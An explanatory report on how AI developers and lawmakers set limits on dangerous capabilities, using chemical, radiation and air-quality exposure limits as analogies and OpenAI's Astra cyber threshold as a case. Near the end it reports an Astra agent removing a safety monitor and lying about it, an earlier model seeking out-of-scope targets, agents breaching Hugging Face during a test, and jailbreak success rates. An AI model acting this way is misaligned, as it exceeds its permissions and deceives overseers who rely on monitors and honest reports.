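# Setting limits on dangerous capabilities in AI releases: ceilings, averages and existing risk

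## What a limit on dangerous capabilities has to specify

A limit on dangerous capabilities is a rule that bars a developer from releasing an AI model, or requires stronger safeguards for its release, once the model can do certain harmful things or help people do them. The severe harms in question are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on critical computer systems, and AI research that moves too fast for humans to oversee. Safeguards are measures that reduce misuse, theft or unsafe behaviour of a model, such as training it to refuse some requests, monitoring its use, restricting access and guarding the files that contain it. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such limits as company policy in late 2023. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

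The limit matters when a developer must decide whether to release a trained model, to whom, and with what safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path into research in sealed computing environments, practical use by the company's own employees, and release to outside customers. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review, and OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards. Reviewers need a limit set in advance to compare the model with. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that decisions about safeguards may become ad hoc without predefined thresholds.

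### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. For example, a rule might require developers to test every model whose training took more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Compute is easy to count, but it is a proxy for danger only because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this link is loose. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a small dangerous model can fall below the threshold while testers spend their time on large harmless ones. The Forum would use compute as a first filter at best.

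A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which a developer must either strengthen a model's safeguards or withhold the model. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for that ability more easily than they can estimate risk, but the test doesn't account for who will use the model or in what circumstances.

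A risk threshold is a stated maximum for the probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators set one when they fix an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This kind of threshold is the most closely tied to what people want to prevent, but it is the hardest to apply to AI. Aviation regulators have records of past failures and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers have little such history and may face unprecedented failures. In principle, a developer would start from a risk threshold and work out which level of capability would breach it, but most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

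### How capability relates to risk

An invented example shows how the two quantities differ. Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, that each has a 1% chance of success using textbooks, search engines and the AI models already on the market, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average. To calculate expected harm, multiply the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would cause, then add the results. Here it is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100 deaths a year. This is the background risk, which is the risk from all sources, including other AI models, before the release in question.

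A developer now releases a model that raises each group's chance of success to 3%. The uplift, meaning the increase in what a person can do with the model compared with doing without it, is two percentage points for each group. Expected harm rises to 300 deaths a year. This is the absolute risk, which includes the background risk. The marginal risk is how much the release changes the risk relative to a baseline, the state of the world chosen for comparison. If the baseline is the world just before the release, the marginal risk is 200 deaths a year.

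Marginal risk can change in ways that a test of the model's ability would not detect. If news of the model led 20 groups to try instead of ten, uplift would stay at two points, but expected harm would double to 600 deaths a year. If safeguards kept the model's help from nine of the original ten groups, expected harm would fall to 120 deaths a year and marginal risk to 20, even though the model's underlying ability had not changed.

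### If-then commitments

Developers connect a capability threshold to safeguards through an if-then commitment. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary. In the primer's example, the capability is advising a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

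Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the capability soon and people who think it will never arrive can accept the same commitment. The second group thinks the commitment will require little beyond some testing.

The commitment still leaves open whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes its member companies as applying two thresholds in sequence: a capability threshold, then a judgement on whether the model, with its safeguards, is acceptable to deploy. The second is in effect a risk threshold, but companies define it in words rather than numbers. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Companies also sometimes add safeguards without proof that a model has reached the capability threshold. The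 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several did so for new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The fullest comparison of these frameworks is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023. It compares the frameworks of 12 companies and finds nine common elements. All 12 frameworks cover deployment safeguards, accountability and future revision, and 11 cover the security of model weights. Nine contain capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, nine address when to test, and eight set conditions for halting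 development. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This is a serious gap, because a threshold does little if the test underestimates the model's abilities.

METR made its count in December 2025, and two of the frameworks have changed since. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, a change GovAI describes as substantial, and had reached version 3.4 by July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1.

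Rules in the EU and California similarly let developers set their own thresholds. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, signatories define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

### The seven choices

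Most of METR's nine elements concern procedure, such as how to test, who oversees the testing and when to revise the policy. Seven choices determine the content of a limit. If its author leaves one out, whoever applies the limit will have to assume an answer.

1. The quantity bounded. It may be compute, an ability, uplift, or expected harm.
2. The level. "No more than 20 additional expected deaths a year" is a level. "Meaningful uplift" becomes one only when somebody decides how much is meaningful.
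3. One event or an average. A ceiling is a limit that no single release or event may exceed, however low the average is. An averaged limit applies to the mean, or the total, over a stated period or number of cases.
4. The averaging period, which is the time over which one calculates an averaged limit. Ten deaths a month and 120 a year allow the same yearly total, but only the yearly limit permits a month with 50.
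5. The baseline. It may be the world as it was in some fixed year, or the world as it is now, with every rival model in it.
6. Whose contributions count. The limit may cover one release, all of one company's models, or all developers together. The last is a total limit. If each release may add 50 expected deaths a year, five developers with one release each may add 250 between them.
7. What follows when a model crosses the line: more safeguards, a narrower group of users, no release, or a halt to development.

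A proposal may specify only some of these. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. They suggested defining the limits by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They also indicated that a developer whose model reaches the first threshold would have to show that it can monitor the model reliably, but they gave no perplexity value for that threshold.

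### The choices in one company's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of capability threshold, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do otherwise. OpenAI said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The table applies the seven choices to version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025.

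| Choice | High threshold for biology and chemistry |
|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Assistance that enables novices to create known threats |
| Level | "Meaningful", with no number |
| One event or an average | Not stated; OpenAI assesses deployments one by one |
| Averaging period | Blank |
| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Whose contributions count | Only the model under review; other developers' models enter when OpenAI judges its safeguards |
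| What follows | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard, and misuse safeguards at that standard before external release |

OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no figure for probability. A risk threshold needs both, so the framework relies on people's judgment. OpenAI sets cut-off scores for its automated tests in advance, but a score above the cut-off is not decisive. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, considers all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject.

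Leaving the period blank causes a different problem, because OpenAI describes the harm behind this threshold as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terror events, and a frequency is meaningless without a period. One additional attack in a century and one additional attack a year are both increases. The format allows for a duration, since OpenAI gives a vague one elsewhere in the same document. Under one test for Critical self-improvement, a speed-up in AI research has to last "for several months".

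OpenAI reviews each deployment separately, so its threshold is in effect a ceiling on single releases. Two models that each fall just short of it would both pass, however much risk they added together. OpenAI measures a model's ability against the tools available in 2021, but when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk other companies' models pose at the time.

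### Open-weight models and models on a company's servers

How a developer can respond to a breach depends on the control it still has after release. When people use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, add filters or switch the model off. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot undo the release because it cannot recall the copies.

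Releasing a model's weights also removes many of its safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can reverse the model's refusal training, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, even if no user could have talked the original model out of refusing. The developer also cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's machine or choose who uses it. In the invented example, safeguards cut the marginal risk from 200 expected deaths a year to 20, but it is prudent to assume 200 for an open-weight release of the same model.

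Discovering a safeguard failure late also does more harm if the model's weights are public. Suppose the developer learns after six months that its safeguards never worked. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, it can end access, and the additional harm stops at about 100 expected deaths. If the weights are public, the harm continues at 200 expected deaths a year for as long as people find the model useful. Such discoveries are likely enough to plan for. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do, because the techniques for drawing out its capabilities keep improving.

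A model can therefore be safe enough to offer through a server but too dangerous to release with open weights, and some companies account for this. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Meta considers whether the planned release is closed, limited or open-weight when it assigns a model's risk level. OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment, in which testers should consider fine-tuning the model (training it further) as an attacker could.

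A thief who copies the weights of a server-based model can strip out its safeguards, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can, so a limit that relies on server access also has to include security against theft. An open-weight release also affects how later releases are assessed. Microsoft, for instance, includes the open-weight models already available in its baseline when it estimates how much a new model adds.

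## How ceilings and averages work in chemical, air and radiation limits

OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry specifies neither an averaging period nor whether it limits single events or an average. Regulators of workplace chemicals, radiation and outdoor air answered both questions decades ago. For many hazards they set two limits, one on average exposure over a shift or several years and one on short peaks. They set both because, for example, a gas that may damage a worker's health through small daily doses over years may also kill within minutes at a high dose. These methods apply to AI only by analogy, so the reasons behind each rule matter more than its numbers.

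### The eight-hour average

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits most airborne chemicals with a time-weighted average, in which each concentration counts in proportion to how long it lasts. An employer multiplies each concentration by the hours the worker spent breathing it, adds the results and divides by the eight hours of a standard shift:

E = (C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ + … + CₙTₙ) ÷ 8

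C is a concentration, usually in parts per million (ppm), T is the number of hours at that concentration, and E is the average, which may not exceed the limit for the substance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (2016) includes an example with a limit of 100 ppm. A worker spends two hours at 150 ppm, two at 75 ppm and four at 50 ppm. The products of C and T add up to 650, and dividing by eight gives 81.25 ppm. The worker breathed air above 100 ppm for a quarter of the shift, but the exposure is legal because the lower concentrations in the other six hours bring the average below the limit.

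Workers often breathe several chemicals at once, so the Code of Federal Regulations also has a formula for mixtures. The employer divides each chemical's concentration by its limit, and the sum may not exceed 1. In the official example, three chemicals at 50%, 22.5% and 20% of their limits add up to 0.925, which is legal. Without this formula, an employer could legally expose workers to ten chemicals at once, each just under its limit. OpenAI's threshold has no formula for adding up the risk from several models.

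### Short-term limits and ceilings

A short-term exposure limit caps the average over any 15 minutes of the day, even when the eight-hour average is low. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, a guide from a US association of workplace health specialists, also recommends that exposures between the eight-hour limit and the short-term limit last less than 15 minutes, happen no more than four times a day, and be at least an hour apart.

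A ceiling is stricter than an average because exposure may not exceed it at any moment. When instruments cannot measure exposure at a single moment, OSHA's rules have the employer check the ceiling with a 15-minute average. How strict a ceiling is in practice therefore depends partly on how quickly instruments can measure exposure.

US agencies assign both kinds of limit to substances that act quickly, according to FEMA's *Occupational Exposure Limits*. Short-term limits aim to prevent effects such as irritation, depression of the central nervous system and irreversible damage from brief exposure (Maier, 2005). OSHA gives chlorine a ceiling of 1 ppm and no eight-hour average.

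Some substances have three limits. For ethylene dichloride, an industrial solvent, OSHA's *Table Z-2* sets an eight-hour average of 50 ppm and a ceiling of 100 ppm, but allows peaks of up to 200 ppm for five minutes in any three hours. Those five minutes still count towards the average, so the employer has to keep average exposure during the rest of the shift below 50 ppm.

For chemicals that have an eight-hour limit but no short-term one, ACGIH recommends as a rule of thumb that exposure exceed three times the limit for no more than 15 minutes at a time, on no more than four occasions a day, and that no 15-minute average exceed five times the limit. The factor of three comes from the statistics of industrial processes. In a well-controlled process, about 5% of short readings exceed 3.13 times the typical one (the geometric mean). More frequent or larger peaks are a sign that the process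 has become erratic, so an employer has reason to investigate them even if nobody has fallen ill.

### A shift that meets the average and breaks the ceiling

OSHA's legal limit for carbon monoxide is an eight-hour average of 50 ppm, with no ceiling. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that researches workplace hazards, recommends an average of 35 ppm and a ceiling of 200 ppm. Both sets of figures appear in OSHA's *Carbon Monoxide*.

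Suppose that a worker spends 7.75 hours in air containing 10 ppm of carbon monoxide and the remaining 15 minutes beside a faulty engine, at 400 ppm. The average is:

(7.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 400) ÷ 8 = 177.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 22.2 ppm

This shift is legal under OSHA's rule and meets the lower average limit NIOSH recommends, but it breaks NIOSH's ceiling because the concentration beside the engine was twice the recommended maximum.

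A 50 ppm average limit for carbon monoxide over eight hours allows 400 ppm-hours of exposure. A worker could receive all of that in 16 minutes at 1,500 ppm if the air was clean for the rest of the shift. In 1989 OSHA considered 1,500 ppm immediately dangerous to life or health, and that year it lowered the average limit to 35 ppm and added a ceiling of 200 ppm. OSHA argued, in reasoning reproduced in NIOSH's *Carbon Monoxide*, that concentrations near 1,500 ppm could occur without a ceiling and that a ceiling would also help control exposure over the whole shift.

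Ceilings can be hard to meet because an employer cannot offset a short period of high exposure with lower exposure later, as it can under an average. The American Iron and Steel Institute submitted evidence that companies could not regularly keep some operations, such as blast furnaces, below 200 ppm through engineering and work practices. OSHA kept the ceiling but let those operations rely more on respirators.

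In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the 1989 limits, and OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) revoked them. The ruling covered the whole table of new limits, so the lack of a carbon monoxide ceiling today is not evidence that short peaks are safe.

### When harm grows faster than exposure

A time-weighted average treats one minute at 400 ppm as equal to 40 minutes at 10 ppm. That is correct only if a minute at 400 ppm does exactly 40 times as much harm as a minute at 10 ppm. The table instead assumes that harm grows with the square of the concentration, so doubling the concentration quadruples the harm. It compares the uneven shift with one at a constant concentration equal to the same average.

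| Exposure | Hours × concentration | Hours × concentration squared |
|---|---|---|
| 7.75 hours at 10 ppm | 77.5 | 775 |
| 0.25 hours at 400 ppm | 100 | 40,000 |
| Uneven shift, total | 177.5 | 40,775 |
| Steady shift, 8 hours at 22.2 ppm | 177.5 | 3,938 |

The two shifts have the same average, but the uneven one does about ten times as much harm. The 15 minutes beside the engine account for 56% of the worker's exposure and 98% of the harm.

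Some real gases follow this pattern. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) estimates the effects of major chemical accidents using toxic load, Cⁿ × t, where C is the concentration, t is the duration and n depends on the substance. Exposures with the same toxic load should injure people to the same degree. HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity* puts n at 1 for methyl isocyanate, so 150 ppm for five minutes is as bad as 25 ppm for 30 minutes. For sulphur dioxide n is 2, so five minutes at 965 ppm is as bad as two hours at 197 ppm, even though concentration multiplied by time is nearly five times as high for the two-hour exposure.

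Ammonia and chlorine also have an n of 2, and hydrogen sulphide has an n of 4. With an n of 4, the uneven shift in the table would have about 3,300 times the toxic load of the steady one. HSE uses an n of 1 for carbon monoxide, so the factor of ten does not apply to it. A burst of carbon monoxide can still be worse than the same amount spread over a day, because the body clears some of the gas during a slow exposure.

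These exponents are rough. HSE derives them mostly from experiments that killed animals, and intends them for accidents rather than ordinary working days. It also usually sets n to 1 when it has no data, so an n of 1 in its tables sometimes reflects only a lack of data. If the true value is higher, and the data come from longer exposures, this default underestimates the danger of short peaks. People could make the same mistake with any hazard, including AI, that they assume to be proportional because they lack evidence.

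The mathematical rule behind these examples is Jensen's inequality. Let h(C) be the harm per hour at concentration C. If the curve of h bends upwards and the concentration varies during a shift, the average of h(C) is greater than h at the average concentration, so the average exposure understates the harm. If the curve flattens out at high concentrations, the average exposure overstates the harm. The average exposure gives the correct harm for every pattern of exposure only if h is a straight line.

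Even when harm rises in proportion to exposure, limiting the average is not enough if the harm is permanent. Clean air in the afternoon lowers the day's average but does not help a worker who died in the morning. ACGIH warns against using a formula for unusual schedules to justify one hour at eight times the limit followed by no exposure for the rest of the shift, even though that pattern meets the eight-hour average limit exactly. Calculating a new average each day also makes sense only if the body has had time to recover. One method that ACGIH describes for longer shifts lowers the limit for both the extra hours of exposure and the lost hours of recovery.

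An average is therefore a fair measure of harm only if the harm is proportional to exposure and people can recover from it.

### The radiation limit for workers

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends limiting workers' radiation doses with both an average and a yearly cap. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, a worker may receive an average of no more than 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year over defined five-year periods, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. A millisievert measures radiation dose, adjusted for biological effect. The limits apply only to doses above the natural background.

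The average allows 100 mSv over five years. A worker who receives 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 mSv meets both parts of the limit. With 60 mSv in the first year and 10 in each of the others, the total is still 100 but the first year breaks the cap. With 50, 50, 10, 0 and 0 mSv, no year breaks the cap but the average is 22 mSv, which is too high.

A cap without an average would be much weaker. ORSIF's *International Framework Comparison*, from a group concerned with radiation safety in medicine, lists the US limit as 50 mSv a year with no averaging. That limit would permit 250 mSv over five years, two and a half times the ICRP's five-year total.

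The case for averaging radiation doses depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses. If the model is right, 100 mSv adds the same risk however it is spread over the five years. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that compares AI with toxic substances, describes a political challenge to the model. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon it, but in May 2025 President Trump, citing no new evidence, ordered the commission to reconsider it and to adopt threshold-based limits within 18 months.

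Replacing the model would affect the averaging as well as the level of the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that doses below 30 mSv a year were harmless. Five years at 20 mSv would then do no damage, while two years at 50 mSv and three at zero might do a good deal, even though both average 20 mSv a year.

Cancer risk also fits poorly with the condition about recovery, since a low dose next year does not cancel the risk from a high dose this year. Averaging remains tolerable because each dose adds only a small probability of illness, but the risk accumulates, and fifty years at the limit would add up to 1,000 mSv. The ICRP therefore holds that dose limits are not enough on their own. It also requires employers to justify each practice that exposes people, and to optimise protection instead of treating the limit as an allowance to use up.

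Radiation can also damage tissue directly, as in a burn, if one part of the body receives a high enough dose. The ICRP therefore sets a separate limit of 500 mSv in a year for the skin, hands and feet, with no five-year averaging. It is not entirely consistent, because its limit for the lens of the eye has the same five-year average and yearly cap as its whole-body limit.

### An air standard that leaves out the worst days

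US standards for outdoor air specify a concentration, an averaging time and a "form", the statistic that officials compare with the limit. For nitrogen dioxide, a gas from vehicle exhausts and power plants, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *NAAQS Table* lists a one-hour limit of 100 parts per billion. The form is the 98th percentile of daily maximum one-hour concentrations, averaged over three years.

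To apply the 100 ppb limit, officials take the highest hourly reading from each day of the year and find the value that 98% of those readings do not exceed. They then average the yearly values over three years. If those values are 92, 97 and 108 ppb, the average is 99 ppb and the area passes, even though the third year's value was above the limit.

The percentile leaves out roughly the seven worst days of each year, which keeps a few days of freak weather from deciding whether an area meets the standard. It also means that the result doesn't depend on how bad those days were. An area that reached 1,000 ppb for an hour on each of the seven days could pass just as easily as one that reached 101 ppb. EPA also limits the annual mean to 53 ppb, but seven hours at 1,000 ppb add only about 0.8 ppb to that mean.

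The limits for lead and carbon monoxide have stricter forms. No three-month average for lead may exceed the limit, and carbon monoxide may exceed its limits only once a year. The 24-hour limit for fine particles has the percentile form too. EPA set it at 35 micrograms per cubic metre in 2006. EPA also limits the annual mean, and it can change the two limits separately. EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms and left the 24-hour limit unchanged.

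A limit on AI incidents in this form would protect poorly against catastrophe. Officials who ranked a year's incidents by harm and discarded the worst 2% would be ignoring the incidents that dangerous-capability limits exist to prevent.

### When to average and when to cap

Averages suit exposures that are frequent, do harm in proportion to their size and allow people to recover. A ceiling is necessary where harm is sudden, grows faster than exposure or cannot be undone. Carbon monoxide needs both, because a 50 ppm average alone permits those 16 minutes at 1,500 ppm, and a 200 ppm ceiling alone would permit 199 ppm all day, every day.

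By analogy, a regulator could reasonably use an average for small AI-assisted frauds, because they are numerous, each does limited damage, and banks can return some of the money. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes another harm that builds up slowly, from a hiring system that consistently ranks certain candidates lower. Help with releasing a pandemic pathogen calls for a ceiling, because years without an attack would not make up for one that succeeded. Cyberattacks include both routine theft and the occasional attack that shuts down a hospital, so they may need both kinds of limit.

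An average also requires more evidence than a ceiling. One brief sample above a ceiling proves a breach, but ACGIH notes that a single brief sample is not appropriate for an eight-hour average. Similarly, a test before release might show that an AI model has an ability above a ceiling, but a regulator would need records of how people used the model after release to calculate average harm.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

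The arithmetic of averages, including Jensen's inequality, applies to AI as much as to chlorine, but the methods for choosing a safe level carry over less well. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and concluded that no other sector shares all its key features. A breach of a workplace ceiling mostly endangers the people in the room, whereas they think advanced AI could cause large-scale, irreversible harm that is hard to predict and crosses borders.

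A chemical such as chlorine will be as poisonous next year as it is now, so toxicologists can keep refining the same estimate. The number of AI models keeps growing, and small changes can alter how safe a model is, as the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* concedes. Users also find new ways to draw out a model's abilities after release. A limit based on last year's tests may no longer reflect the hazard, even if nobody has changed the model.

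Gas drifts wherever the air carries it, and past readings give a fair idea of future ones. People who misuse AI, however, look for the weakest safeguards and the most vulnerable victims, and an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) may also search for a way past safeguards. An attacker who knows how a limit works can plan around it, for example by doing a whole year's permitted harm in a single day. A regulator therefore cannot treat peaks in AI harm as random variation around a stable average, as the rule of thumb for workplace chemicals does.

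Averaged limits depend on low periods to offset high ones. A chemical also cannot copy itself, so an employer who finds a leak can lower the concentration by closing the valve and ventilating the room. But anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them without loss, and an agent with sufficient access might copy its own. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot create a low period.

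## Ceilings on single releases and single events

Most limits on dangerous AI are ceilings. Company frameworks mainly set how capable a single model can be before its developer must add safeguards or stop work. Lawmakers have more often set a threshold for the harm caused by a single event, measured in deaths or dollars. Neither approach adds up the harm from models and events that fall below these limits.

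OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A ceiling suits such harm better than an average does, so OpenAI's choice of capabilities partly reflects this distinction. Slower risks tend to fall outside the framework. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because persuasion did not meet the revised criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

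### Cyber thresholds at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's two cyber levels depend largely on how well a model can, without help, find software flaws and write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system). Google defines its single cyber level by the harm that the model's help could add.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Protect the weights to OpenAI's High standard; add misuse safeguards before external release; guard against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
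| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems; or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Protect the weights at security level 2+; before external release, reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and support that judgement with a safety case |

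OpenAI's High and Critical levels are closer together than their names suggest. *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that High already covers a model that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. A Critical model can do this across "many" critical systems with no human involved, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many. Yet the consequences differ greatly. OpenAI may keep training a High model while it prepares safeguards for release, but it has to make a Critical model safe during development, whether or not it plans to release it.

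Google's testers set an alert threshold, which should warn them that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model does reach that level, Google can keep developing it, but an internal governance body has to accept the remaining risk before any external release. The body bases its decision partly on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Google may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers.

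Security level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to a standard by RAND, a US research institute. Google acknowledges that state hackers might want a model this good at cyberattacks. It still doesn't recommend a higher level, because automated defences could limit the damage from a theft and tighter security would slow innovation. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends, for instance if it judges the benefits of releasing the weights to outweigh the risks.

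Google's threshold is unusual because it uses expected harm. A model that helped with many serious attacks could in principle reach it through their combined harm, even if no single attack was catastrophic. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe abilities and don't include the number of attacks.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still responding to the breach when the first test results came in for GPT-6 Astra, a model then in development that was not involved in the breach.

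On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof that Astra had these capabilities, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including in training.

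OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. (Reinforcement learning is a training stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour.) The largest planned run was still on hold, and many other tasks had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure computing environments. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

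On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in the process. In expert-led assessments, it escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

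The threshold requires exploits in many critical systems, and this evidence comes from a browser, an operating system and a browser component. OpenAI applied the stricter label, although it could have argued that two or three targets are not "many".

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, but did not give everyone access to the model's most advanced cyber functions. It planned to offer those first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people doing defensive work.

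### What OpenAI delayed and what it released

Astra still reached the market, but the ceiling contributed to a delay of several weeks, tighter controls on training and restricted access to the most dangerous functions. The delay had other causes too. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach and the need to harden its training systems.

OpenAI wrote in version 2 of the framework, in 2025, that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified Critical-standard safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and designated Astra four days later, using the old definition of Critical.

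OpenAI can reply that it had specified the safeguards by then, though only in blog posts. *Path to Astra* requires protection against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model, and it describes the measures for each. It is hard to judge whether that amounts to a Critical standard, because OpenAI never published a test that such a standard has to pass. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had argued that the sections on safeguards give little detail about the level of assurance required, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra case supports that criticism, because a rule that halts development "until we have specified" safeguards lets the company end the halt by specifying them.

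The safeguards themselves improved considerably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, whereas Sol refused 59%. The remaining 8.5% still matters to a persistent attacker. Suppose that someone tries ten jailbreaks and that each has an independent 8.5% chance of working:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The attacker would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, and a chance above 99% against Sol. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, and they leave out OpenAI's further defences, including classifiers that block dangerous answers and closer monitoring of high-risk accounts. They show only why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

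OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests that instructed it to develop exploits, while Astra never tried. But this result does not guarantee good behaviour outside the simulation. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it.

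Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards could slow or stop harmless tasks, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops. Attackers and the people who fix flaws use the same skill to find them, so a strict limit on it has safety drawbacks as well as commercial ones.

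OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026, but it has changed some of its practices. On 18 November it wrote that it now uses safety cases, requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. These changes reduce the older approach's reliance on a single decision at release, which was a weakness, but they do not replace the published definitions of High and Critical.

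### Laws that count deaths and dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

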